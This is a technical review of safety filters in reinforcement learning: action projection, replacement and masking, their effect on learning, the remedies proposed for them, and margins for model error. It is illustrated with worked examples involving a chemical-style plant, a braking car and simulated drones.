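Projection also depends on estimates that no data supports. Suppose two networks both give the exact cost of every safe pair of flows, but one has its overall minimum at (2, 1) and the other at (1.2, 1.8). Data from the plant can't show which is right, because the plant never executes either action. Projection turns (2, 1) into (1, 0) and (1.2, 1.8) into (0.2, 0.8), so the executed action depends on how each network extrapolates. Searching the safe set for the lowest-cost action gives (0.2, 0.8) with both networks.

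The same restriction must also apply during training. Q-learning updates each estimate using the lowest estimate in the next state, and Gros and colleagues point out that this minimum must range over safe actions only. Otherwise the estimate could be based on later actions that the filter forbids.

Minimizing Q over the safe set can be harder than projecting onto it. With linear constraints, projection is a small quadratic program, but a neural network's estimate of Q may have many local minima inside the safe set. For policies trained by gradients, Gros and colleagues correct the gradient instead. They expect the performance lost to projection to vary from problem to problem, but they did not investigate how large the loss is in practice.

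### Learning with the filter in place

This result seems to contradict a theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac, which states that a filtered policy can reach the same return as the best safe policy.

The task is to earn the highest expected return while avoiding the failure set with probability 1. Let Ω be the largest control invariant set outside the failure set. For a state x in Ω, the safe action set U(x) contains the actions after which every possible next state is still in Ω. A filter φ takes the state and the proposal and returns the action to execute. Oh and colleagues call it *perfect* if it has two properties:

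- φ(x, u) is in U(x) for every proposal u.
- φ(x, u) = u whenever u is already in U(x).

Projection onto U(x) has both properties, but so does a filter that replaces every unsafe proposal with some fixed safe action.

The policy then learns in a filtered environment, where proposing u has the same consequences and reward as executing φ(x, u). This is *safe-environment training*, in which the filter is part of the environment and the learner observes only the filter's effects.

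The theorem has three parts. The machine stays in Ω throughout training, whatever the policy proposes. If a learning algorithm converges in ordinary environments with bounded rewards, it also converges in the filtered one. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

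The proof of the last part compares two equations. Let V(x) be the highest expected return from state x, r the reward and x′ the next state. For the best safe policy,

V(x) = max over a in U(x) of r(x, a) + γE[V(x′)]

In the filtered environment, the policy can propose anything, but the machine executes φ(x, u):

V(x) = max over all u of r(x, φ(x, u)) + γE[V(x′)]

By the first property, φ(x, u) is always in the safe set U(x), and by the second, every action in U(x) is φ(x, u) for some proposal u. Both equations therefore maximize over the same set of executed actions. Because γ is below 1, each has only one bounded solution, so the two solutions are the same.

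The learned policy's return in the filtered environment equals the machine's return in reality, because the executed actions, states and rewards are the same in both.

For projection, Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the optimal values are the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or the policy.

### What the theorem assumes

Oh and colleagues state four groups of assumptions:

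- Ω is non-empty and closed, and the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities satisfy standard technical conditions that make the expectations well defined.
- Every training run starts in Ω. A car that starts 8 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second is already outside it.
- The rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the machine's behaviour change over time. A pump that wears out breaks this assumption unless the state includes its wear.
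- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet in practice, because a perfect filter requires knowing Ω exactly, and engineers can only approximate Ω for most machines.

The second part of the theorem also requires the learning algorithm to converge, and the usual conditions for convergence, such as trying enough different actions, must still hold with the filter in place. Convergence has been proved for some algorithms, such as Q-learning with a table of values, but it usually isn't guaranteed when training a large neural network. The theorem also doesn't put a limit on how long training takes.

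### Why the two results agree

Gros and colleagues found that a policy performs worse when it learns without accounting for the projection. Oh and colleagues let the policy learn from the projection's effects.

In the plant, when a learner in the filtered environment proposes (2, 1), it observes the cost of the executed action (1, 0), which is 10. It records this cost against its own proposal, and so learns that (2, 1) is a bad one. With enough exploration, it finds that proposing (0.2, 0.8) has a cost of only 3.6. Proposing (1.2, 1.8) has the same cost, because projection turns it into (0.2, 0.8), so the learner has no reason to prefer either proposal.

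The policy therefore needs the same filter after training. If it has learned to propose (1.2, 1.8), removing the filter would put the total flow 2 units over the cap. Switching to a filter that replaces unsafe proposals with (0.5, 0.5) would keep the plant safe but raise the cost to 4.5.

Oh and colleagues cite Gros and colleagues among the sources of a "common misconception" that filtering limits performance. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter doesn't limit performance if it is present during training. Their theorem doesn't rule out a performance loss for a policy that learned without the filter. Such a policy may also keep proposing unsafe actions, and earlier studies they cite found that the repeated corrections can make the machine oscillate.

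### The car experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated safe-learning tasks. The robot was a small car with two independently driven wheels, and each action set the torque on both. In one task, it had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle while staying inside a square wall. They ran each method with five random seeds.

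Both of their filters replace an unsafe proposal with an action from a fallback policy they had trained to keep the car safe, rather than projecting the proposal onto the safe set. The *value-based* filter uses a neural network that estimates whether the car can stay safe. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the proposal only if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation.

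There were no violations in either task with the rollout-based filter. The value-based filter allowed some because its network makes errors, but it allowed fewer than either unfiltered method. One unfiltered method was soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that also trained the filtered policies. Without a filter, SAC's only safety measure was to end the episode after a violation. The other unfiltered method was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits average costs.

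In the goal task, both filtered policies matched unfiltered SAC's return. In the circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned faster than the others and finished with a higher return. A perfect filter can't raise the best achievable return, so unfiltered SAC had presumably not found its best policy. The filter may have helped by keeping the car away from the wall, where the policy would have learned little of use.

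CPO earned much less reward than the filtered policies within the same training budget. With longer training, it caught up with them in the goal task, but in the circle task it still earned less than the policy with the rollout-based filter. The comparison is not entirely even, because CPO's networks had 64 neurons per layer and the others had 256.

The violation counts also leave out the fallback policy's own training, which took 2 million simulated steps. The main comparison of task policies used 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. Using the filter on a real machine would require a good simulator or another safe way to obtain the fallback policy. The same filter can then serve many tasks, as long as the machine and the failure set stay the same.

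These results are consistent with the theorem but can't confirm the part about optimality, because nobody knows the best safe return in these tasks. They also don't show how well projection would have done.

### The largest set or a convex one

Oh and colleagues' theorem requires the filter to allow every safe action, while the guarantee of a unique projection requires a convex set. A filter can't meet both requirements if the full safe set isn't convex. Markgraf and colleagues call their convexity assumption mild because convex subsets are common in practice. But a convex subset of a nonconvex safe set leaves out some safe actions, so the theorem doesn't apply to a filter that projects onto one.

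Suppose the designer of the small plant adds a safety margin by lowering the cap from 1 to 0.8. By the same argument as before, a policy that learns with this filter can still find the best allowed action. But that action is now (0.02, 0.78), which has a cost of about 4.4 instead of 3.6, and more training can't reduce that cost.

The loss can be much larger when the task requires the missing actions. In the earlier example of the drone and the pillar, a policy trained with the convex subset would never learn to get past the pillar.

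Projecting onto the full non-convex set would satisfy the theorem, as long as a fixed rule breaks ties between equally near actions. The proof doesn't require the nearest point to be unique or the projection to be continuous. As with any non-convex projection, though, the projected action can jump when the proposed action changes slightly, and the nearest safe action is harder to find.

A fallback filter avoids the search because it only checks whether the proposed action is safe and, if not, substitutes a known safe action. But its output can also jump. If the fallback action in the plant is (0.5, 0.5), the filter leaves a proposal of (0.9, 0.1) unchanged but replaces (0.91, 0.1) with (0.5, 0.5). Projection would change (0.91, 0.1) only to (0.905, 0.095).

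### Replacement and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) divides methods with hard guarantees into three groups. *Action projection* executes the nearest safe action. *Action replacement* executes some other safe action, usually one supplied by a fallback controller or drawn at random from the safe set. *Action masking* restricts the policy to safe actions before it chooses.

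Replacing an unsafe proposal with a fixed safe action, which requires no learning, can do better than projection when the proposal is far from the best safe action. For the proposal (2, 1), the fixed action (0.5, 0.5) has a cost of 4.5, while the projected action has a cost of 10. Projection does better than the fixed action when the proposal is only slightly unsafe, such as (0.3, 0.8), which projects to (0.25, 0.75) with a cost of about 3.6.

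Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a drone steady at one point. The drone could move only in a vertical plane and had six state variables and two action components. All the methods used the same control invariant set, so the comparison isolates the effect of the correction. They trained five standard learning algorithms with ten random seeds each.

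Every method prevented all violations, and replacement with random safe actions did best on average on the drone. The following results are from test episodes after training, without any penalty for corrections. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Learning algorithm | Score with projection | Score with random replacement | Steps changed by projection | Steps changed by random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
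| TD3 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 26% | 12% |
| SAC | −0.20 | −0.15 | 52% | 5% |
| DQN | −0.09 | −0.05 | 12% | 0% |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.31 | −0.39 | 47% | 23% |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.34 | −0.13 | 46% | 2% |

Random replacement scored better with four of the five algorithms, but most of the differences were not much larger than the standard deviations, and some were smaller. On the pendulum, most combinations scored about the same.

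The advantage of replacement also depended on how the filter chose the new action. When the filter used the fallback controller's action instead of a random one, TD3, SAC and discrete PPO scored about the same as with projection, and continuous PPO scored slightly better. When the researchers also subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction, all four did slightly better with the fallback controller than with projection. This benchmark is therefore better evidence for random replacement than for replacement in general.

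Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection gives weaker results because it places the executed action on the boundary of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions for the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, almost no safe actions may remain.

The same thing happened to the car with half-second steps. At 15 metres from the wall, the filter changed +1 to 0, which left full braking as the only safe command at the next step. A random safe command, between −5 and 0, would average −2.5. After half a second at −2.5, the car would have about 2.7 metres more than it needs to stop, so a range of commands would still be safe.

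Random actions from inside the safe set probably suit a drone that only has to stay near one point. They would presumably do worse in a task where the best actions are on the set's boundary, such as driving as fast as the limits allow. Krasowski and colleagues ask for tests on more complex tasks.

They also found projection difficult in practice, because small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the system needed a fallback anyway. They therefore advise against projection unless the engineer already has a control barrier function or a predictive controller. They also propose projecting to a point inside the boundary, at a distance that the system learns.

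### Later tests of masking

Masking gave mixed results on the drone, but Krasowski and colleagues used a simple version that could only represent box-shaped safe sets aligned with the action components and centred on the full action range. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three versions for more general convex sets.

The *ray mask* shrinks the full action range towards the centre of the safe set until it fits inside. Suppose each flow in the small plant can range from 0 to 2. With the cap of 1, the safe set is a triangle centred at (1/3, 1/3). The mask moves (2, 1), which is on the edge of the full range, to the edge of the triangle at about (0.57, 0.43). It also moves proposals that are already safe. For example, (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.35, 0.35), and the policy has to propose (2, 2) to execute (0.5, 0.5).

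The ray mask isn't a perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' sense, because it changes safe actions. But the step of their proof that compares the two maxima requires only that every safe action be reachable. The ray mask meets this requirement, so it doesn't lower the best achievable return.

With the *generator mask*, the policy chooses a point in a cube, and a linear formula maps that point into the safe set. The *distributional mask* sets the probability of choosing an unsafe action to zero, without remapping the actions.

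Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with random replacement and with unmodified PPO on four tasks, using ten random seeds. The average returns after training were:

| Task | PPO alone | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot avoiding an obstacle | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
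| Drone in three dimensions | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Two-legged walker | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested |

The masks performed about as well as random replacement on the drone task and far better on the other two. In the walker task, the limit was on the total power of six joints, and more than 92% of the full action range exceeded it. Random replacement would therefore swap most of an untrained policy's proposals for random actions, which may explain why the robot learned so little. A mask preserves more of each proposal, including how the joints move relative to one another.

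Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on the point robot and the two drones, that masking has the advantage when the safe set isn't too small a part of the full range of actions. The safe set covered about 70% of that range for the point robot and 25–28% for the drones. But masking had a large advantage on the walker, where the safe set covered only 8%. The type of task may matter more than the size of the set.

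Stolz and colleagues did not test projection, so their results don't show whether it would do better or worse than masking. Their masks also need a convex set whose centre and boundary can be computed, so, like projection, they have trouble with obstacles that can be passed on either side. Training the walker with the distributional mask took about 170 times as long as with PPO alone, which was too slow for a full test. The ray mask took 2.7 times as long as PPO alone, and random replacement took 2.5 times as long.

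The view that replacement performs best still rests largely on the 2022 benchmark. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the benchmark for this claim and adds that replacement is often the easiest method to implement. Ease of implementation may matter more to an engineer with limited computing time, because a fallback filter needs only one safe action at each step, while masking needs a description of the whole set of safe actions.

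## How does projection change what the agent learns?

In principle, a policy that trains behind a perfect filter can reach the best safe return. Whether it does in practice depends on the information the learning algorithm gets. Projection removes some of that information by mapping many proposed actions to the same executed action, so the algorithm may be unable to determine which way to change its proposals.

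### Learning from a critic

Most algorithms for continuous actions are *actor-critic* methods, which train two networks at once. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates Q(x, u), the expected return from taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards, so a higher Q is better here. After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate closer to a target, which is the reward plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next state and action. Then it adjusts the policy to raise the critic's estimate for the policy's own action, following the critic's slope with respect to the action, ∇Q. Where the slope is zero, the policy doesn't change.

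An engineer can add a projection to this process in two ways. One is safe-environment training, where the filter counts as part of the environment, so the critic estimates the value of proposed actions, including unsafe ones.

In *safe-policy training*, the projection is the last layer of the policy. The algorithm stores executed actions, so the critic learns the value of safe actions only, and its output for unsafe actions is meaningless. The algorithm therefore also has to project the next action when it computes the critic's target. To update the policy, it backpropagates the critic's gradient through the projection into the network, which requires software that can differentiate the solution of an optimisation problem. The update uses the exact effect of the proposed action on the executed action, whereas the critic in safe-environment training has to infer this effect from data.

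### The gradient through the projection

Let u be the proposal and p the executed action. By the chain rule, the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters θ is the average over visited states of

∇θ u · M · ∇Q(x, p)

The matrix M describes how p responds to small changes in u. If u is already safe, p equals u and M is the identity matrix.

Suppose the proposed action u is unsafe, all the limits are linear, and the executed action p meets some of them exactly, each with a positive multiplier. If the proposal changes by a small enough du, the same limits stay active. The executed action then changes by some dp that lies along every active boundary, so aᵢ·dp = 0 for each active limit. The correction u − p is a sum of multiples of the active vectors aᵢ both before and after the change, so du − dp is too. The change du therefore splits into dp, which lies along the active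 boundary, and a perpendicular part, which has no effect on the executed action.

Let the columns of N be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions along the active boundary. Then dp = NNᵀdu, so

M = NNᵀ

Gros and colleagues prove this as a special case of a formula that also covers curved boundaries. They assume the active limits are independent of one another. The formula fails at proposals where a limit is just becoming active, but these have probability zero.

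A curved boundary weakens the gradient further. The earlier example projected a drone's proposed velocity of (3, 4) onto a disc of radius 1. The proposal is five times as far from the centre as the executed velocity, so moving the proposal sideways by 0.1 moves the executed velocity by about 0.02. The projection removes the component of the gradient perpendicular to the circle and divides the rest by five.

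When k independent limits are active on an action with d components, the gradient passes through the projection in only d − k directions. At a corner of a two-dimensional safe set, two limits are active, so no gradient remains. The car's action has only one component, so whenever the filter changes the command, the policy gets no gradient in that state. Updates from other states can still change the command there, because the same network produces the commands in all states.

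### A policy that stops improving

For the two buildings, let the action now be a pair of changes in flow, as in Yu and colleagues' plant, so that negative values make sense. The constraint is still u1 + u2 ≤ 1. Suppose that the reward for an executed action v is

−(v1 − 0.5)² − (v2 + 0.5)²

The best action is (0.5, −0.5), which has a reward of 0 and satisfies the constraint with room to spare.

The policy proposes (2, 1), and the system executes (1, 0), which has a reward of −0.5. The gradient of the reward at (1, 0) is (−1, −1), so lowering both components would increase the reward. But the boundary runs along (1, −1), so M maps any vector (a, b) to ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). This makes the update zero, because M maps (−1, −1) to (0, 0), and the policy keeps proposing (2, 1) however long training lasts.

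Other starting points can lead to the same result. A policy that starts at (2, 0.5) executes (1.25, −0.25). The part of the slope along the boundary moves the proposal to (1.75, 0.75), where the system again executes (1, 0) and learning stops. The action (1, 0) is the best on the boundary, but every better action lies in the direction that M removes.

The normal cone at (1, 0) is the set of directions that project back to that point, so all proposals in it produce the same next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. In safe-policy training, the resulting loss of gradient is known as the *zero-gradient problem*.

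Leaving M out of the update would help in this example, since a step along (−1, −1) moves the proposal straight back towards the safe set. But Gros and colleagues show that omitting M generally biases the gradient, and they recommend including it. A network uses the same parameters in many states, so a change that has no effect in one state can make the action worse in another.

### A flat critic

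Safe-environment training has the same problem, even though it never differentiates the projection. The critic learns the value of proposals, and the proposals (1.5, 0.5), (2, 1) and (3, 2) all yield −0.5, so an accurate critic is flat along (1, 1) beyond the cap. By the chain rule, its gradient at (2, 1) is M∇Q(x, p), the same zero vector as before. With exact critics, both forms of training give the same update.

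Real critics are inexact because a network fits a smooth surface to a limited number of samples, and these errors can help. Just below the cap, the reward rises in the direction (−1, −1). A critic that rounds off the edge will continue that slope a little way beyond the cap, so a proposal there can get back into the safe set. Errors can also create a slope in the opposite direction, which pushes the proposal further out. In safe-policy training, by contrast, M removes the perpendicular part of the slope however inaccurate the critic is.

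Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated drone held in one state. They trained a critic on random actions and then updated the policy 50 times. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With safe-environment training, the policy's proposed action never entered the safe set, and the safe action nearest to it was not the best one. With safe-policy training, the policy made no progress in the perpendicular direction. A critic's errors therefore don't reliably solve the problem.

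### Why stochastic policies can avoid the choice

A *stochastic* policy draws each proposed action from a probability distribution, usually a bell curve around a mean. Projection moves unsafe proposals to the boundary of the safe set, sending many to the same point, so probability concentrates there. The executed actions then have no ordinary probability density, which the standard update requires.

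Gros and colleagues prove that the update can instead combine the density of the original proposal with the *advantage* of the executed action, which is how much better that action turns out than the policy's average in that state. If the advantage is positive, the update makes the original proposal more likely.

Some algorithms, such as A2C, calculate the advantage from the rewards and from a critic that estimates only the value of each state. Because this critic never takes an action as input, the updates use the same proposals, states and rewards whether the filter belongs to the environment or the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same starting parameters, both forms of training produce identical networks after every update. The result doesn't cover algorithms whose critic takes the action as input.

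Aliasing still slows such a policy's learning. If its mean is (2, 1) and each component has a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one proposal in 400 falls below the cap. With a standard deviation of 1, about 8% do. The other proposals are projected onto the boundary, so their rewards differ only by where they land on it. The rare safe proposals provide evidence that lower flows are better, so the average update isn't zero, but learning from them takes many samples.

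### Penalties on the correction

The most common remedy in safe-environment training is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

w‖u − p‖²

The weight w sets the penalty's strength. With w = 0.5, the proposal (2, 1) has a penalty of 1 and (3, 2) has a penalty of 4, so the critic is no longer flat. The penalty adds a slope of (−1, −1) at (2, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, each update shrinks the correction by a tenth, so a policy that starts by proposing (2, 1) proposes about (1.1, 0.1) after 22 updates. A constant penalty would not have this effect, because it would be the same for (2, 1) and (3, 2). Markgraf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which proportional penalties often worked better than constant ones or none, and report that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this on real quadrotors.

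The penalty changes the objective, but it does not change the best executed behaviour for a deterministic policy that can represent any action, because the policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the best safe action directly. The penalty does affect a policy with random exploration. Suppose that the reward equals the executed action, the limit is 1, and each proposal is 0.2 above or below the mean with equal probability. Without a penalty, a policy with a mean of 1.2 or more always executes 1. With w = 10, the best mean is 0.85, and the average executed action falls from 1 to 0.825.

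A reward penalty can't fix safe-policy training, because the critic's slope still has to pass through M. The penalty can instead be subtracted from the policy's training objective, so that its gradient reaches the network without going through the projection. This *extra policy loss* also changes the objective, and it depends only on the present correction, so it doesn't penalize a proposal for leading to large corrections later. It also stops acting at the boundary. In the running example, it moves the policy towards (1, 0) but not towards (0.5, −0.5). OptLayer (Pham et al., 2017) used a related method, with one update for the proposal, including a penalty, and another for the executed action.

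Markgraf and colleagues propose adding a second critic, the *penalty critic*, which takes the proposal as input and estimates the discounted sum of present and future penalties. The policy update subtracts the slope of this estimate from the ordinary safe-policy gradient. This gives the same objective as a reward penalty in safe-environment training. In their illustrations, the policy moved into the interior of the safe set with the penalty critic but stayed on the boundary with the extra loss. They attribute the difference to the penalty critic's information about later corrections. The critic's smoothing probably contributes too, since an exact penalty on the present correction flattens out at the boundary in both methods.

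### Remedies that leave the reward alone

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, avoid differentiating the projection. They use a Frank-Wolfe step, which starts at the executed action and moves part of the way towards the safe action furthest in the direction of the critic's gradient. They then train the policy to output the resulting action.

In the running example, let each change of flow range from −3 to 3. The slope at (1, 0) is (−1, −1), so the furthest safe action in that direction is (−3, −3). Moving a tenth of the way there gives (0.6, −0.3), which raises the reward from −0.5 to −0.05. Every point between the two actions is safe because the safe set is convex. The objective doesn't change, but the algorithm must solve an extra optimisation problem for each state in the update.

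Another option is to replace the projection with a smoother filter. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mix the proposal with an action from a known safe controller:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposal + λ × safe action

The weight λ depends on the state and rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. Suppose the safe controller leaves both flows unchanged and λ is 2/3. The proposal (2, 1) then becomes about (0.67, 0.33), and the filter multiplies the gradient by a third in every direction instead of removing one direction. The policy can learn to propose (1.5, −1.5), which the filter turns into the best action. The mixing also cuts the standard deviation of random exploration to a third, so the machine explores less when the risk is high.

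This leaves the reward unchanged but restricts what the machine can do. With λ = 2/3 and proposals between −3 and 3, each component of the executed action stays between −1 and 1, and the filter changes even safe proposals. The mix can still be unsafe, since a proposal of (3, 3) would become (1, 1), which exceeds the cap. Cao and colleagues use a local linear approximation to derive λ from a limit on the probability of an unsafe action, and they allow a separate hard check on the action. They tested the method in simulation and used it to train a policy on a physical cart-pole, a cart that balances an upright pole.

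### What the comparison measured

Markgraf and colleagues first released their comparison in 2025, and Markgraf and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They tested TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, and A2C on four simulated tasks:

- balancing a pendulum
- keeping a drone steady in a vertical plane
- steering a point robot to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which always lies between the start and the goal
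- running a battery and a heat pump in a building, to keep the temperature comfortable and the electricity bill low

Each method had seven training runs, and they evaluated each run on ten random seeds. They tuned the learning settings without a filter and reused them everywhere. For each remedy they tried weights w of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The following table contains the average test returns for TD3, with the best weight for each remedy:

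| Task | Safe-environment, plain | Safe-environment, reward penalty | Safe-policy, plain | Safe-policy, extra loss | Safe-policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Plain safe-policy training did much worse than plain safe-environment training on every task except the pendulum. Several safe-policy runs never converged, while all the safe-environment runs did. This fits the theory that critic errors lessen the effect of aliasing in safe-environment training but not in safe-policy training.

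Both remedies for safe-policy training raised its returns on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on three of them, where the best actions are often inside the safe set. The extra loss did better in navigation, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles and the best safe actions are usually on the boundary. In statistical tests on each task, safe-policy training with at least one of the two remedies matched or beat safe-environment training with a penalty.

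That comparison somewhat favours safe-policy training, which had two remedies with four weights each, while the other form of training had one remedy with four weights. The researchers picked the best weights from the test results. The returns also varied widely. In navigation, for example, the standard deviations were about 20, while the best averages for the two forms of training differed by less than 7.

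Safe-policy training is also much slower, taking 3.6 to 12.5 times as long as safe-environment training over 10,000 training steps. The extra time is spent differentiating the projection, so the plain version was about as slow as the improved ones. The difference was smallest in navigation, where the filter only has to check whether a point lies in a given set.

With A2C, the two plain forms performed identically, as the theory predicts. On the pendulum, the return was −177 without a remedy, −25 with the best reward penalty and −7 with the best extra loss. In navigation, every remedy lowered the return. A penalty weight of 2 reduced it from −19 to −56 and raised corrections per episode from 57 to 100, although the penalty was meant to discourage them. Plain A2C had a higher return in navigation than any version of TD3, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the choice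 of remedy.

The A2C results for building energy are less reliable. The reward penalty and the penalty critic should give identical results there, but the published values differ. The values for the extra loss exactly match those for TD3, which suggests a copying error.

### Gradients from a simulator

Some newer algorithms compute the gradient of the reward by differentiating a simulator of the machine, rather than relying on a critic alone. This can speed up training, but every gradient from the simulator must pass through the filter to reach the policy. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) tested projection and the ray mask with one such algorithm, SHAC. The ray mask pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set, which weakens the gradient along the line from the centre to the action but doesn't remove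 it. If the full action range and the safe set are concentric discs of radius 3 and 1, a third of the gradient along that line remains.

They ran ten training runs per method on versions of the pendulum, drone and building tasks. The averages leave out runs that failed to converge:

| Task | Return without a filter | Return with projection | Return with ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 | −8 | −8 |
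| Drone | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Building energy | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |

On the pendulum, two of the ten runs with projection failed to converge. The pendulum's action has only one component, so projection removes the whole gradient whenever it intervenes. One run also failed without a filter, so the counts alone are weak evidence of harm. The drone results show the harm more clearly. With the extra policy loss term, projection performed about as well as unfiltered training, and failures on the pendulum fell from two to one.

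The ray mask sometimes did worse than projection. With PPO, which doesn't differentiate through the simulator, the mask's return on the building task was −339,006, compared with −2,293 for projection, although three of the ten projection runs failed. The mask also took almost twice as long to compute.

Walter and colleagues tried two changes to the ray mask. The first ignores the mask when computing the gradient, much like leaving out M. This closed the gap to unfiltered training on the drone, where the best actions are mostly safe, but five of the 30 runs across the three tasks failed. The second is a *hyperbolic* mask, which leaves actions near the centre almost unchanged and moves unsafe ones close to the boundary. With the same two discs, it moves an action from distance 0.5 to about 0.46, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary mask. An action at distance 2 ends up at about 0.97, but only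 7% of the gradient along the line from the centre remains. A filter that behaves more like projection therefore loses more of the gradient. Combined with the extra policy loss, the hyperbolic mask had the best result on the drone, and all its runs converged.

### Tuning the filter as well

Learning can also change the filter's parameters. In the running example, lowering the cap from 1 to 0 would turn the proposal (2, 1) into (0.5, −0.5), the best action, without changing the policy. A gradient with respect to the cap is therefore useful even where the gradient with respect to the proposal is zero.

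Chen and colleagues use gradients of this kind in the barrier-filter tuning described earlier. The parameter α moves the boundary of the permitted actions, and the distance weights move the projected action along it. Any positive α satisfies the barrier condition's requirements, so the tuning can improve performance without giving up safety. So far, the method covers linear systems with linear controllers, which are far simpler than neural network policies.

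### Running the policy without its filter

As the plant example showed, a policy trained with a filter may still need that filter after training. With the car, this dependence can be more dangerous. Suppose the agent is rewarded for getting close to the wall quickly. With a barrier filter, a policy that always proposes full acceleration does well, because the filter does all the braking. Without the filter, a car following the same policy from 15 metres away at 10 metres per second hits the wall after 1.2 seconds, at almost 16 metres per second.

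The number of corrections a policy needs after training gives an indication of how much it depends on projection. In the experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, a drone policy trained using TD3 with plain safe-environment training needed an average of 194 corrections per episode, apparently out of 200 steps. Adding a reward penalty with a weight of 2 reduced this to 46 and also raised the return. The policy from safe-policy training needed corrections at almost every step, and adding the penalty critic at the same weight reduced this only to 135 per episode.

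On the building task, the TD3 policies with a reward penalty of weight 1 or 2 needed no corrections in the test episodes, so they would have behaved the same in those episodes without the projection. However, they performed worse than the policy without a penalty, with returns of −23.1 and −20.9 compared with −16.1. The policy without a penalty needed about 17 corrections per episode.

Seven training runs with ten seeds each give 70 test episodes per weight. Even if all 70 were independent, finding no corrections would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 4% of episodes. Where corrections are frequent, their number doesn't measure how badly the machine would behave without the filter. The first unsafe action could take it to states that the filter kept it out of during training, so the policy would not have learned how to recover from them.

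## What happens when the model, the sensors or the solver are wrong?

A safety filter's guarantee applies to the machine its model describes, which may differ from the real one. Suppose engineers tested the car's brakes on a dry road and set the filter's braking limit to 5 metres per second squared, but the road is now wet and the tyres can provide only 4. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the filter starts full braking 10 metres from the wall, where h = d − v²/10 reaches zero. The filter's condition has held up to this point, but the car needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop. At the wall, the square of its speed is still 100 − 2 × 4 × 10 = 20, so it hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second.

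The predictive filter with half-second steps brought the car to this state because it leaves braking until the last moment. The barrier filter with α = 1 never needed to brake harder than 3.9 in the earlier example, so it would also have stopped the car on the wet road, but only by luck, since nobody had chosen α for wet roads. With α = 2, the same run would have needed about 4.7, and the car would have hit the wall.

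### Leaving room for a wrong model

The standard answer is to plan for the worst error the designers consider possible. Suppose the car's real braking can fall short of the command by up to w. The states from which it can certainly stop are then those with

d ≥ v²/(2(5 − w))

At 10 metres per second, the required distance is 10 metres for w = 0, 12.5 for w = 1, 16.7 for w = 2 and 50 for w = 4. As w grows, the safe set shrinks slowly at first and then very quickly. The car also has to keep these distances on dry days, when it doesn't need them.

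For a general machine, let the error add an unknown δ to the action, with ‖δ‖ ≤ w. The error can then lower dh/dt by at most w‖∇h·g‖, so the robust barrier condition is

∇h·(f + ga) ≥ −αh + w‖∇h·g‖

This is still a half-space, with its boundary moved inwards, so the filter can still project onto it. The extra term alone doesn't make the filter valid, because with w = 1 and the old h, the condition at h = 0 requires braking at 6, which the car can't do. The designers also have to replace h with d − v²/8 so that the brakes can always meet the condition. At 15 metres and 10 metres per second, the filter with α = 1 then brakes at 4 instead of 2.5.

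Choosing w is the hard part. If it is too small, the guarantee is false, and if it is too large, the filter may have no permitted actions left. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) estimate a similar margin while the machine runs. They start with a large margin that they assume is safe, and test smaller ones against the model's observed errors. In their example, each candidate margin has a score that starts at 1. The score rises by 5% after every step in which the error stays within the margin, and falls by 45% after every step in which it doesn't.

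If the true chance of exceeding the margin were always 10% or more, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20, which takes 62 steps in a row without exceeding the margin, is therefore good evidence that the margin is large enough. But it only shows that the risk was below 10% at some point in the past, so the method adds a buffer in case conditions get worse. The method was tested only in simulation.

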